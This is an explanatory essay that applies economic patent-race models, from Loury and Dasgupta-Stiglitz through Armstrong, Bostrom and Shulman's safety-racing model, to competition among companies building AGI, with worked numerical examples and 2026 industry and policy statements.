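# Patent-race theory and the race to build AGI: does a huge prize for the winner reward unsafe speed?

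## Races for a single prize, and why AGI is described as one

A patent race is a contest in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed gets the reward. Economists began to model such contests mathematically around 1980 to find out whether rivals spend more on research than is good for society. Other researchers now apply those models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. A small number of companies are trying to build AGI, and many of the people involved expect whoever gets there first to gain far more than anyone else. Some of them also think that a badly made AGI could kill everyone. The early models didn't include that kind of danger, but researchers have added it to newer ones to study whether rivals give up safety as well as money to win.

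### Why societies reward inventors

In *Innovation* (2021), a survey of their field, the economists Bryan and Williams explain that inventors need protection because rivals can often just copy their inventions. A firm can often copy a new engine, for example, whereas to compete with a car factory it has to build a factory of its own. The first unit of an idea is expensive and each later unit costs almost nothing, so competition drives the price down towards the cost of copying, and the inventor never recovers the cost of the research. Jeremy Bentham defended patents on this ground two centuries ago, arguing that they let an inventor reap what he has sown.

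A patent gives the inventor the right to stop others from exploiting the invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. This makes an idea that everyone could use for free artificially scarce. A cash prize avoids the scarcity, but somebody has to know in advance what the invention is worth, and has to keep the promise to pay once it exists. Some inventions need neither a patent nor a prize because, as Bryan and Williams point out, a firm may already have enough of a head start to profit without a patent, or may stumble on the invention during ordinary production.

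Even a patent holder collects only part of an invention's value. The rest is a *spillover*, a benefit that goes to people other than the inventor. An engineer who changes jobs, for example, takes what she has learned to her new employer. Because firms ignore spillovers, they tend to do too little research. *Business stealing*, the part of a firm's gain from research that is only a rival's loss, encourages them to do too much. For example, a heart drug slightly better than the existing ones can take nearly the whole market while leaving patients hardly better off. The *social optimum* is the choice a planner would make after counting everyone's gains and losses. In the heart-drug case, the planner would count the small improvement in patients' health but not the sales that moved from one company to another.

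Theory does not settle which of these forces is stronger. Bryan and Williams report that spillovers have been stronger in ordinary corporate research. They cite one well-known estimate that the return to society is at least twice the return to the firm, even after allowing for races and business stealing. This is a reason to start out somewhat in favor of large rewards.

### What changes when only the first is paid

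Suppose two drug companies each have an even chance of reaching a new drug first, and the prize, V, is worth $100 million to the winner and nothing to the loser. If one company spends another $10 million, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent and the drug arrives a month sooner. Its expected winnings rise by 15 percent of $100 million, or $15 million, which leaves an expected profit of $5 million on the extra spending. The rival's expected winnings fall by the same $15 million.

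Society benefits only by getting the drug a month sooner. If the drug is worth $100 million to society, the same as the prize, and the discount rate, r, is 5 percent a year, that month is worth about $0.4 million, but the company spent $10 million to gain it. The drug would have to be worth about 24 times the prize to society for the extra spending to break even. The rival can also spend an extra $10 million, which makes the chances even again and leaves both companies poorer. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, built general models of contests like this one.

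How much of this happens depends on how unequally the reward is split. A pure winner-take-all prize goes entirely to the first to succeed, but in practice the split varies. If the winner in the example took $70 million and the runner-up $30 million, the companies would be competing for the $40 million difference. The same extra chance of winning would then be worth only $6 million, so no company would pay $10 million for it.

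### Four things that "racing" can mean

People who say that companies are racing may mean that the companies spend more in total than they would without the contest, or that they duplicate work, as when two laboratories pay for the same experiment and each keeps the result secret. They may mean that the companies finish sooner, which is good if the invention is useful and harmless. Or they may mean that the companies take less care by running shorter tests, having fewer people work on safety, or releasing a product before anyone understands it.

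A race model can predict more speed, more danger or more spending without the other two, often because its author has held them fixed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a given pool of resources among more firms makes the industry faster and more dangerous, even if total spending does not rise. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, companies choose only how much of their computing power goes into making models more capable, and safety effort is fixed. In Gan's scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a speed limit that binds them all at once, they would take 69 months. These figures follow from assumed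 inputs and are not a forecast. The 69 months is not the social optimum either, because the limit is set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone else.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains a third model, in which two firms advance at the same fixed pace and choose only when to stop. Excessive competition therefore leads them to go too far.

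The vast sums that AI companies spend are not, on their own, evidence that they are cutting corners on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, argues that competition to be first raises research spending but can lead to too much safety research or too little, depending on how well safety research pays compared with other kinds. Safety work also overlaps with product improvement, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and sells better.

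### Why people compare AGI to a patent race

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A single system that could do the jobs of a programmer, an accountant and a research chemist would be an example. The boundary is not sharp. OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chip company Nvidia were already invoking AGI's arrival when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Unlike a patent, which an office grants to a named winner on a known date, AGI has no official award, so being "first" means being far enough ahead to benefit from the lead.

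A lead might bring lasting benefits if AI does the research that produces better AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes an AGI capable of accelerating its own progress, with major changes following surprisingly quickly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, a company a few weeks ahead today could later be years ahead in what its systems can do. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

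The winner of a race to AGI may not be able to keep its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap with the American leaders. A leader whose work rivals can match within months has little more than a head start. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that the case for racing overestimates the private benefits of winning and underestimates the risks.

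The expected gains are called a *windfall*: profit, or control over future resources, far beyond normal business returns. A company would have one if its systems did most of a country's office work and it kept a large part of what employers used to pay in wages. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), describes one possible future in which a few companies control superintelligence and hold power through it, though he says he would much prefer a decentralised outcome. Governments think in similar terms. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that people who hold such beliefs will compete as if the prize were real, whether or not it is. But whether the competition is worth having depends heavily on whether those beliefs are correct.

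The race to AGI also carries a shared danger. A drug company that loses a patent race loses its research budget, but a company that stays out of the AGI race still suffers if a rival's system causes a catastrophe. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, stresses in its account of the Bueno de Mesquita model that abstaining therefore does not protect a company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the race to AGI the sharpest form of a general type of race in which catastrophe would hit everyone, the winner's prize is large and later arrivals get little.

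The contestants describe their position in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

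### Useful innovation or dangerous speed?

Does promising whoever builds AGI first a vast share of future wealth pay for useful innovation, or for dangerous speed?

Defenders of the large reward can argue that investors will not fund frontier AI for an ordinary return, because it demands enormous spending years before anyone knows whether it will pay off. They can add that if AGI leads to new medicines and faster science, most of the benefit will go to people who never owned a share in the company, so even a huge windfall could be a small part of the total. Every year of delay would then harm people, including patients who die of diseases that AGI would have helped to cure. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that society will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect it from powerful AI that behaves badly. He adds that this must not become an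 excuse for recklessness.

Critics reply that the last part of the reward only encourages one company to reach AGI some weeks before the next. Several companies are close together, so if the leader vanished, another would probably get there soon after. The easiest way to gain those weeks may be to skip safety work. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, having AGI a month sooner is worth about 0.4 percent of its total benefit. Let q be the chance that the technology is safe. If hurrying lowers q by even half a percentage point, society loses more than the month was worth, even before counting D, the harm from a catastrophe.

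The result of that sum depends heavily on its inputs. Someone who thinks delay causes many deaths would value the month more and accept more risk to get it. Someone who thinks faster companies also learn faster about safety would deny that q falls at all. The prize could also have been the right size for starting the industry but be too large now that several companies are near the goal. Much of the disagreement is about how much time the extra reward saves and how much it reduces safety.

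### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Mathematical models show which results follow from which assumptions. They can show that firms would keep racing even when each expects to lose by racing, but not that real firms are in that position. Simulations put numbers into a model to estimate the size of an effect, and the estimates are only as reliable as those inputs. Gan takes some of his inputs from the judgments in another group's worked example, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and reruns the model with a 25 percent chance.

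In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced against another player and chose between safe and unsafe development. They often chose the unsafe option, even in the version where it carried the highest risk to themselves. It is unclear whether the board of an AI company would behave like these volunteers, many of whom were from South Africa or Poland.

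Statistical studies of past innovation races cover real firms with real money at stake, but researchers can't control the conditions, and in none of these races could the winner's mistake have killed the loser. The studies provide evidence mainly about spending, duplicated effort and the quality of rushed work.

The AI companies' record is the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret, because there are few companies, they keep much of what they do private, and their statements serve several purposes. A company that asks for regulation may be worried about catastrophe, but it may also want a rule that relieves it of the pressure to keep up with its rivals, as UChicago Harris notes of the firms in the Bueno de Mesquita model. Its requests to governments are therefore weaker evidence than what it gives up to be cautious. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to a long history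 of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

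## Patent-race theory: why rivals spend too much

Two papers that predate the patent-race models explain much of the waste those models describe. *Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) studied inventions that people make too early. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) studied the profit a person can make by knowing something before everyone else.

### The farm that somebody settles too early

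Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* explains Barzel's model with farmland. Farmers in the East can earn 200 a year from their tools and labour. An empty plot in the West would earn them less now, because few people live nearby to buy the crop, but its yield grows by 10 a year and will reach 200 in year 20. The best plan is to farm in the East until year 20 and then move.

Now suppose the law gives the plot to whoever settles it first. A farmer who moves in year 19 gives up 10 that year and owns the whole surplus afterwards, so somebody will do it. Somebody else will then move in year 18 to beat him, and so on back through earlier years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the process stops in year 10, when the plot yields only 100. Measured in year-20 money, the settler loses 1,100 before year 20 and gains 1,100 after it, so the race to own the land has used up everything the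 land was worth.

Haddock describes ways to save some of that value. The government can auction the plot, so the winner pays for the surplus in cash and has no reason to move early. An invention that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to auction, so patent law lets the first inventor own it for a limited time. A shorter patent reduces the reward for being early and moves the invention back towards its best date. Haddock doesn't recommend abolishing patents, because inventors also have to recover the cost of finding out what is possible.

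### The profit in knowing first

Hirshleifer's main example is also about corn. Suppose each person in a community owns claims to next year's harvest that pay 200 units of corn if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. A claim to one unit in good weather sells for 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim to one unit in bad weather sells for 0.5. A woman who privately learns that the weather will be good can sell her 80 bad-weather claims, which will soon be worthless, for 40 units today. She can then use the 40 units to buy 133 more good-weather claims, which leaves her with 333 units after the harvest instead of 200.

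If everyone had learned the news at the same moment, prices would have changed at once and each person would still have ended up with 200. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to be the only person who had it. A forecast has some value to society if people can act on it, for example by planting a different crop. Even then, the private gain is far larger than the value to society, because most of it is money that other people lose.

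An inventor is in a similar position. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years failing to enforce the patent. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney was also the first person to know that the prices of cotton land, slaves and warehouse sites were about to change, and could have speculated on them. Such profits don't depend in any fixed way on how useful an invention is. They may be more than enough to reward the inventor or much too little, and Hirshleifer did not conclude that patents were unnecessary.

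He also showed that disagreement increases the waste. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run and society gains $5 from learning which horse is fastest. An owner who is sure of his own horse expects to make $90 by betting on it, too little to pay for the race alone. But if several owners are each sure of their own horse, they will share the cost. Rivals who all overestimate their chances can therefore pay for a contest they would have called off if they had agreed about who was likely to win.

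### Loury's model, step by step

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which n identical firms pursue the same invention. Each firm pays an amount x once, at the start, and gets a *discovery rate* h(x), the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that nobody has yet. A firm with a discovery rate of 0.1 a year would take ten years on average if it worked alone. Spending more raises the rate, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

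The winner takes the whole prize, V. Loury describes the reward as an income that lasts forever, and V is the value of that income at the moment of discovery. He also sets spillovers aside, so the invention is worth V to society as well as to the winner, and any waste must come from the race.

Let a be the combined discovery rate of a firm's rivals. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−(a + h)t). In the next short interval dt the firm succeeds with probability h·dt, and a prize won at time t is worth V·e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate. Adding up these possibilities over all future moments, and subtracting what the firm paid, gives

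expected profit = V·h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

The firm may make the discovery, at rate h, or a rival may make it, at rate a, while the prize loses present value at rate r. The firm's expected winnings are V times h/(h + a + r), its own rate as a share of the sum of all three.

The firm chooses x and takes its rivals' spending as given. It keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. If h′ is the increase in the discovery rate that one more dollar buys, that point is where

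V·h′·(a + r) / (a + h + r)² = 1

Since the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount, and a equals (n − 1)h. The condition for each rival becomes

V·h′·[r + (n − 1)h] / (nh + r)² = 1

A planner doesn't care which firm succeeds. She adds up the discovery rates and maximises V·nh/(nh + r) − nx, which gives

V·h′·r / (nh + r)² = 1

The conditions differ only in that the firm has r + (n − 1)h where the planner has r. The planner hurries only because a later benefit is worth less. A firm has the same reason, but it could also lose the prize to a rival, which happens at the rate (n − 1)h. This extra term, which represents business stealing, makes delay worse for the firm than for society, so the firm keeps spending after the planner would have stopped.

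### Two rivals and a prize of $100 million

Suppose two firms compete for $100 million, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and a firm that spends x million dollars has a discovery rate of 0.05√x, so quadrupling its spending doubles its discovery rate. With s = √x, the planner's condition simplifies to s(2s + 1)² = 50, which gives s = 2, so the planner has each firm spend $4 million. The firms' own condition is s(2s + 1)² = 50(s + 1), which gives s ≈ 3.51, so each firm spends about $12.3 million.

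Under the planner, the two firms have a combined discovery rate of 0.2 a year, so the invention takes five years on average. Its expected value today is 100 × 0.2/0.25, or $80 million, which leaves society $72 million after $8 million of spending. As rivals, the firms take 2.9 years on average, which raises the expected value to $87.5 million, but they spend $24.6 million between them. They spend $16.6 million more than under the planner to add $7.5 million of value, so society is left with about $63 million.

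As with the two drug companies earlier, most of what a firm gains by spending more is its rival's loss. When both are spending $4 million, one more dollar brings a firm $3 in expected winnings, but society gains only $1. Each firm expects a profit of $36 million if both spend $4 million, and about $31 million if both spend $12.3 million. Both would therefore be better off at the lower level, but neither can make its rival spend less.

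A larger prize widens the gap between the rivals' spending and the planner's. If the invention is worth $200 million instead of $100 million, both to the winner and to society, the rivals spend about $24.8 million each, twice as much as before. The planner raises her figure only from $4 million to about $6.8 million. She gains little by hurrying an invention she already expects soon, whereas the rivals are competing for the whole $200 million.

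The prize can also grow while the invention's value to society stays the same, for instance if the winner gains power over an existing market and takes money that used to go to others. With a prize of $200 million and a social value of $100 million, the rivals still spend $24.8 million each, while the planner would still choose $4 million. Society gets about $41 million of a possible $72 million. For AGI, it therefore matters a great deal how much of the expected windfall would be new wealth and how much would be taken from people who have it now.

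### Free entry and the disappearing prize

So far the number of firms has been fixed. But each rival in the example expects a profit of about $31 million, which attracts more firms. Loury found that once there are at least two firms, each new one makes the others spend less, because their chances of winning fall. Total effort still rises, and the invention arrives sooner.

The size of this effect depends on the cost of entry. Suppose each firm must first pay $5 million to set up a laboratory. A planner would then open two laboratories and have each spend $4 million on research, as before. If anyone may enter, ten firms do. The tenth enters because it expects to make about $5.2 million before the set-up cost, while an eleventh would expect only $4.7 million and stays out. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

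| | Research spending per firm | Average wait | Left for society, no set-up cost | Left for society, set-up cost of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner with two firms | 4.0 | 5.0 years | 72 | 62 |
| Two rivals | 12.3 | 2.9 years | 63 | 53 |
| Three rivals | 10.5 | 2.1 years | 59 | 44 |
| Ten rivals | 4.3 | 1.0 year | 52 | 2 |

With ten firms, the invention comes after one year instead of five, but almost none of its value is left. Economists call this *rent dissipation*, where a rent is the part of a reward that exceeds the cost of earning it. The settler in Barzel's model loses the rent by moving too early, while the firms here lose it by building too many laboratories and spending too much in each. Loury showed that the laboratories are also too small, because fewer, larger ones could produce the same total discovery rate for less money.

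Haddock distinguishes entering a race from entering an ordinary profitable industry, where economists usually welcome new firms. When a firm enters a market that a monopolist controls, output rises and prices fall, so customers gain more than the monopolist loses. A firm that enters a race for a fixed prize mostly adds to the cost of the race. Low average profits among the racers don't show that the prize was the right size, because firms would enter until they just broke even whether it was too large or too small.

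### Monopolists, patents nobody uses and risky research

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 model of research under uncertainty is close to Loury's, and they too found that competition can push research past the social optimum. Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that they simplified by assuming each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total discovery rate, much as a wheat farmer ignores his own crop's effect on the price of wheat. Each laboratory is then the right size, and the waste depends on how many there are. Vickers notes that this number can be higher or lower than a planner would choose, so overinvestment is less certain than in Loury's model.

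Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that a monopolist may invent early to keep others out. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, but each firm would earn $40 million if an entrant patented a rival product. The monopolist would lose $60 million a year and the entrant would gain only $40 million, so the monopolist will pay more for the patent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery built a model on this reasoning in 1982. Jennifer Reinganum objected that the entrant can spend more than the monopolist when nobody knows how long the research will take. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the result depends on which firm commits its money first. Vickers, who reviewed the dispute, thought that no assumption about the order of moves was entirely satisfactory when each firm decides only once.

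A race for patents can also produce inventions before anyone needs them. In *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert modelled an economy that depends on a natural resource and can invent a new technology. If the economy starts with enough of the resource, competition for the patent makes technical progress too fast. Some patents then "sleep": the owner has the technology but doesn't use it yet, like Barzel's early settler holding land that isn't yet worth farming. A monopolist, by contrast, invents too slowly.

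Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competing firms may do their research too fast while taking too little risk. They meant the risk that a project fails technically. For example, a drug company might choose a slight variation on a known compound over an unfamiliar approach that would probably fail but could lead to a much better medicine. If the unfamiliar approach fails, the company loses its money and nobody else suffers. Their finding therefore does not imply that AI companies are too careful about catastrophe.

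The patent-race models from this period leave out safety. Firms in these models can go faster only by spending more, not by skipping tests, so the only harm from overinvestment is wasted money.

### Paying at the start or paying along the way

Loury's firms pay for everything at the beginning, like a company that builds a laboratory and can't get its money back. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, let firms pay as they go, like a company that employs researchers until somebody makes the discovery. If x now means spending per year, expected profit becomes

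(V·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r)

less any fixed cost. The change looks small, but it reverses one of Loury's results. In Lee and Wilde's model more rivals make each firm try harder.

A firm that wins today gets the prize but gives up its chance of winning later. When more rivals enter, that chance is worth less, so the firm gains more by winning today and is willing to spend more to do so.

With the numbers from the earlier example and no fixed cost, each firm spends about $3.6 million a year when there are two rivals and about $4.3 million when there are three. But the race ends sooner with three, after 3.2 years on average instead of 5.3, so each firm's expected spending over the whole race falls from about $19 million to about $14 million. Vickers makes this point in general terms and concludes that the contradiction with Loury is partly an illusion, because one model treats spending as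 a lump sum and the other as a yearly rate. When he combined the two kinds of cost in one model, an extra rival could raise or lower a firm's effort.

Rivals still overinvest under Lee and Wilde's assumptions. A planner running two laboratories would spend about $1.3 million a year in each, well under half of what the rivals spend. The number of firms in the race is a poor guide to how much each one will spend, but in both models the rivals together spend more than they should.

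### Races in which laggards give up

In the models so far, no firm can be ahead, because a firm's discovery rate depends only on what it spends. A firm that has searched for five years without success is no closer to a discovery than it was on the first day. Vickers remarks that, properly speaking, these are not models of races, "for in races past efforts do matter". The basic models also assume that all firms are alike and that only the first to invent gets anything, as Reinganum (1989) notes in *The Timing of Innovation*, a survey of the field.

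Reinganum's earlier model let firms change their spending over time, and they spent more towards the end. Vickers traced this to how she valued the prize. She discounted the firms' costs but not their reward, so the reward grew more attractive each year. She also set a fixed end date for the race. When Vickers discounted both costs and reward and removed the end date, the firms spent at a constant rate, as in a version of Lee and Wilde's model, so flexible spending alone did not let one firm pull ahead.

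In other models, firms make progress. Suppose two equally good firms must each complete a series of steps, one is a step ahead, and luck plays no part. The firm behind knows that the leader could respond to any burst of effort and still finish first. Anything it spent would be wasted, so it gives up. The leader can then go at the pace it would have chosen alone. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. A firm that values the prize more or does research more cheaply can also make its rival give up, even if it is no closer to the finish.

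Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that, under some conditions, even a tiny head start can be enough to make rivals drop out. This depends mainly on whether the firm behind can leapfrog, meaning take the lead without first drawing level. A laboratory that might overtake everyone with one good idea has a reason to stay in the race, and its rivals then have a reason to keep spending.

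When progress depends partly on luck, firms that fall behind don't always quit, but the gap between rivals still affects how hard they compete. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), where both firms step up their efforts if the follower catches up. In one model from Vickers's thesis, which resembles a tug-of-war, the firms compete hard only when they are close together. Once one has a lead, both slow down markedly and the leader will very likely win.

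These models suggest that the waste is greatest in close races, and that much of it could end once one company is clearly ahead and its rivals give up. Whether they give up depends partly on how easily they could still overtake the leader. If AI companies can copy one another's methods within months, none of them may ever get far enough ahead for the others to quit.

It may also matter whether the firms are trying the same approach. In Loury's model, each firm's luck is independent, as if each were exploring a different route. When Vickers made the firms' luck more correlated, fewer stayed in the race, and under some conditions those that remained tried harder. In the extreme case, where every firm would succeed or fail with the same method, a weaker firm has little chance of beating a stronger one through luck.

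### When rivals spend too little

The models that predict overinvestment usually give the winner the invention's whole value and the losers nothing. Both assumptions matter. With large enough spillovers, firms do too little research in spite of the race. Comparing the firm's condition with the planner's shows where the balance lies. Rivals spend the right amount when the invention's value to society, divided by the prize, equals

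1 + (n − 1)h/r

Rivals spend too little if the ratio is higher than this, and too much if it is lower. In the example with a prize of $100 million, each rival has a discovery rate of 0.175 a year and the discount rate is 0.05. The invention would therefore have to be worth about 4.5 times the prize, or $450 million, to justify what the rivals spend.

The same formula gives the right prize for an invention of known value. If the invention is worth $100 million to society, a prize of about $33 million would lead two rivals to spend $4 million each, the amount the planner would choose. Smaller prizes would produce too little research. The ratio of social value to prize is 3 here instead of 4.5 because firms race less hard for a smaller prize, so spillovers have less business stealing to offset.

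Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, used a two-firm model like Lee and Wilde's to examine what happens when the loser also gets something, for example by imitating the winner. In his first example, the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, and each firm's effort is 0.167, about twice the level that would be best for the two together (0.085). In his second example, the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, so both get 0.23. Each firm's effort then drops to 0.073, a little more than half the best level, which rises to 0.129.

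In general, Doraszelski found, firms overinvest when staying in the race is worth more to them than losing it, and underinvest when losing is worth more. If a firm would receive a large payoff from a rival's success, it benefits from the rival's research, so each waits for the other to do the work. In his second example, a firm's place in the race is worth 0.158, less than the 0.23 it would get from losing today. He also calculated the prize that would correct overinvestment when the loser gets nothing. For an invention worth 0.23 to society, that prize is 0.112, a little under half the invention's value. This is a larger fraction than the third in the Loury example, so the right prize depends on details of the research as well as on the value of the result.

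Doraszelski's calculation assumes that somebody knows what the invention is worth and sets the prize to match. Nobody has done this for AGI, but the formula can still be applied to assumed numbers. Suppose an AI company believes that its rivals have a combined discovery rate of 0.5 a year, so that they would take two years on average to build AGI. At a discount rate of 5 percent, AGI would have to be worth eleven times the prize before the company's spending fell short of the social optimum. At 20 percent, which implies that society and companies are much less patient, it would have to be worth 3.5 times the prize.

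## Models in which rivals give up safety to go faster

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race in which rivals can skip precautions to get ahead, an option the patent-race models left out. Several later models of AI races build on this one.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In this model, n teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and ideas, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system is safe with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

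A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how bad the team thinks a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

A bigger winner-take-all prize raises enmity (e) just as more hostility would, so enmity need not involve any hatred. If the winner gets a prize V, the losers get nothing and each team loses D in a disaster, then e = V/(V + D). So e is 0.5 when the prize equals the loss from a disaster, and 0.75 when the prize is three times that loss.

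Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, its chance of avoiding disaster. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay when

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting its rival to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead Δ is larger than e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff slightly lower than the 0.2 it gets by losing. With e = 1 and the same lead, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

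Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, talent matters more to the result than skipping precautions does. The average gap between the best team and the second best is μ/(n + 1). For μ below e, the average risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

With e = 1 and μ = 0.5, the risk is about 83 percent for two rivals and 92 percent for five. It is higher with five because the top two are usually closer together. Halving e lowers the risks to 67 and 83 percent.

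Teams can fear a catastrophe much more than they want the prize and still take large risks. If a disaster would be ten times as bad for each team as winning the prize would be good, e is 0.09, but two rivals still run a risk of disaster of about 17 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise to give away part of the prize. Such a promise reduces the risk by lowering e.

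Giving up safety doesn't change who wins, much as extra spending by Loury's identical firms leaves their chances equal. In every version of the model, the most capable team wins, as it would have if all the teams had taken full precautions. The model doesn't represent time, so it gives no estimate of how much sooner AGI would arrive.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. These teams all choose the same safety level, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. But the cut also makes its system more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), which is higher than the average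 safety level of μ/(e(n + 1)) when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the average risk of disaster, in percent, calculated from the formulas.

| Rivals | e | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75 | 83 | 83 |
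| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 78 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Without information about capabilities, a team can't tell whether a cut would change the result, and the cut might only make its own victory more dangerous. With two rivals, e = 1 and μ = 2, teams without this information take full precautions, while teams that know everyone's capability still cut safety whenever they are close.

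Knowing rivals' capability can also make a race safer, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. For this reason, when e and μ are both 0.5, two teams are safer if they know each other's capability than if each knows only its own.

The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states. Their measure of decisiveness, m, describes how much a small advantage matters. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent if m is 50. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

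They also give the atomic bomb as an example of how ignorance can drive a race. American scientists built it partly because they feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Publishing each AI company's progress could similarly reassure a leader who overestimates its rivals, or show companies in a close race how little separates them.

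### Racing for something that is bad on average

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Once that number passes a critical level, each firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, and that each firm counts a catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 billion, whoever causes it. With two equal firms, the risk of catastrophe is 4 percent. Each firm has a 48 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth $48 billion on average, and an expected loss of $40 billion from catastrophe, so its expected gain is $8 billion.

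Now suppose six firms are racing, each puts less into safety, and the risk rises to 12 percent. Even the winner can expect to lose $32 billion. Before anyone knows who will win, each firm's expected loss is about $105 billion. But if one firm leaves and the risk falls only to 11 percent, that firm gives up its chance at the prize and its expected loss rises to $110 billion. All six would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each does better by staying in the race than by being the only one to leave.

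In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

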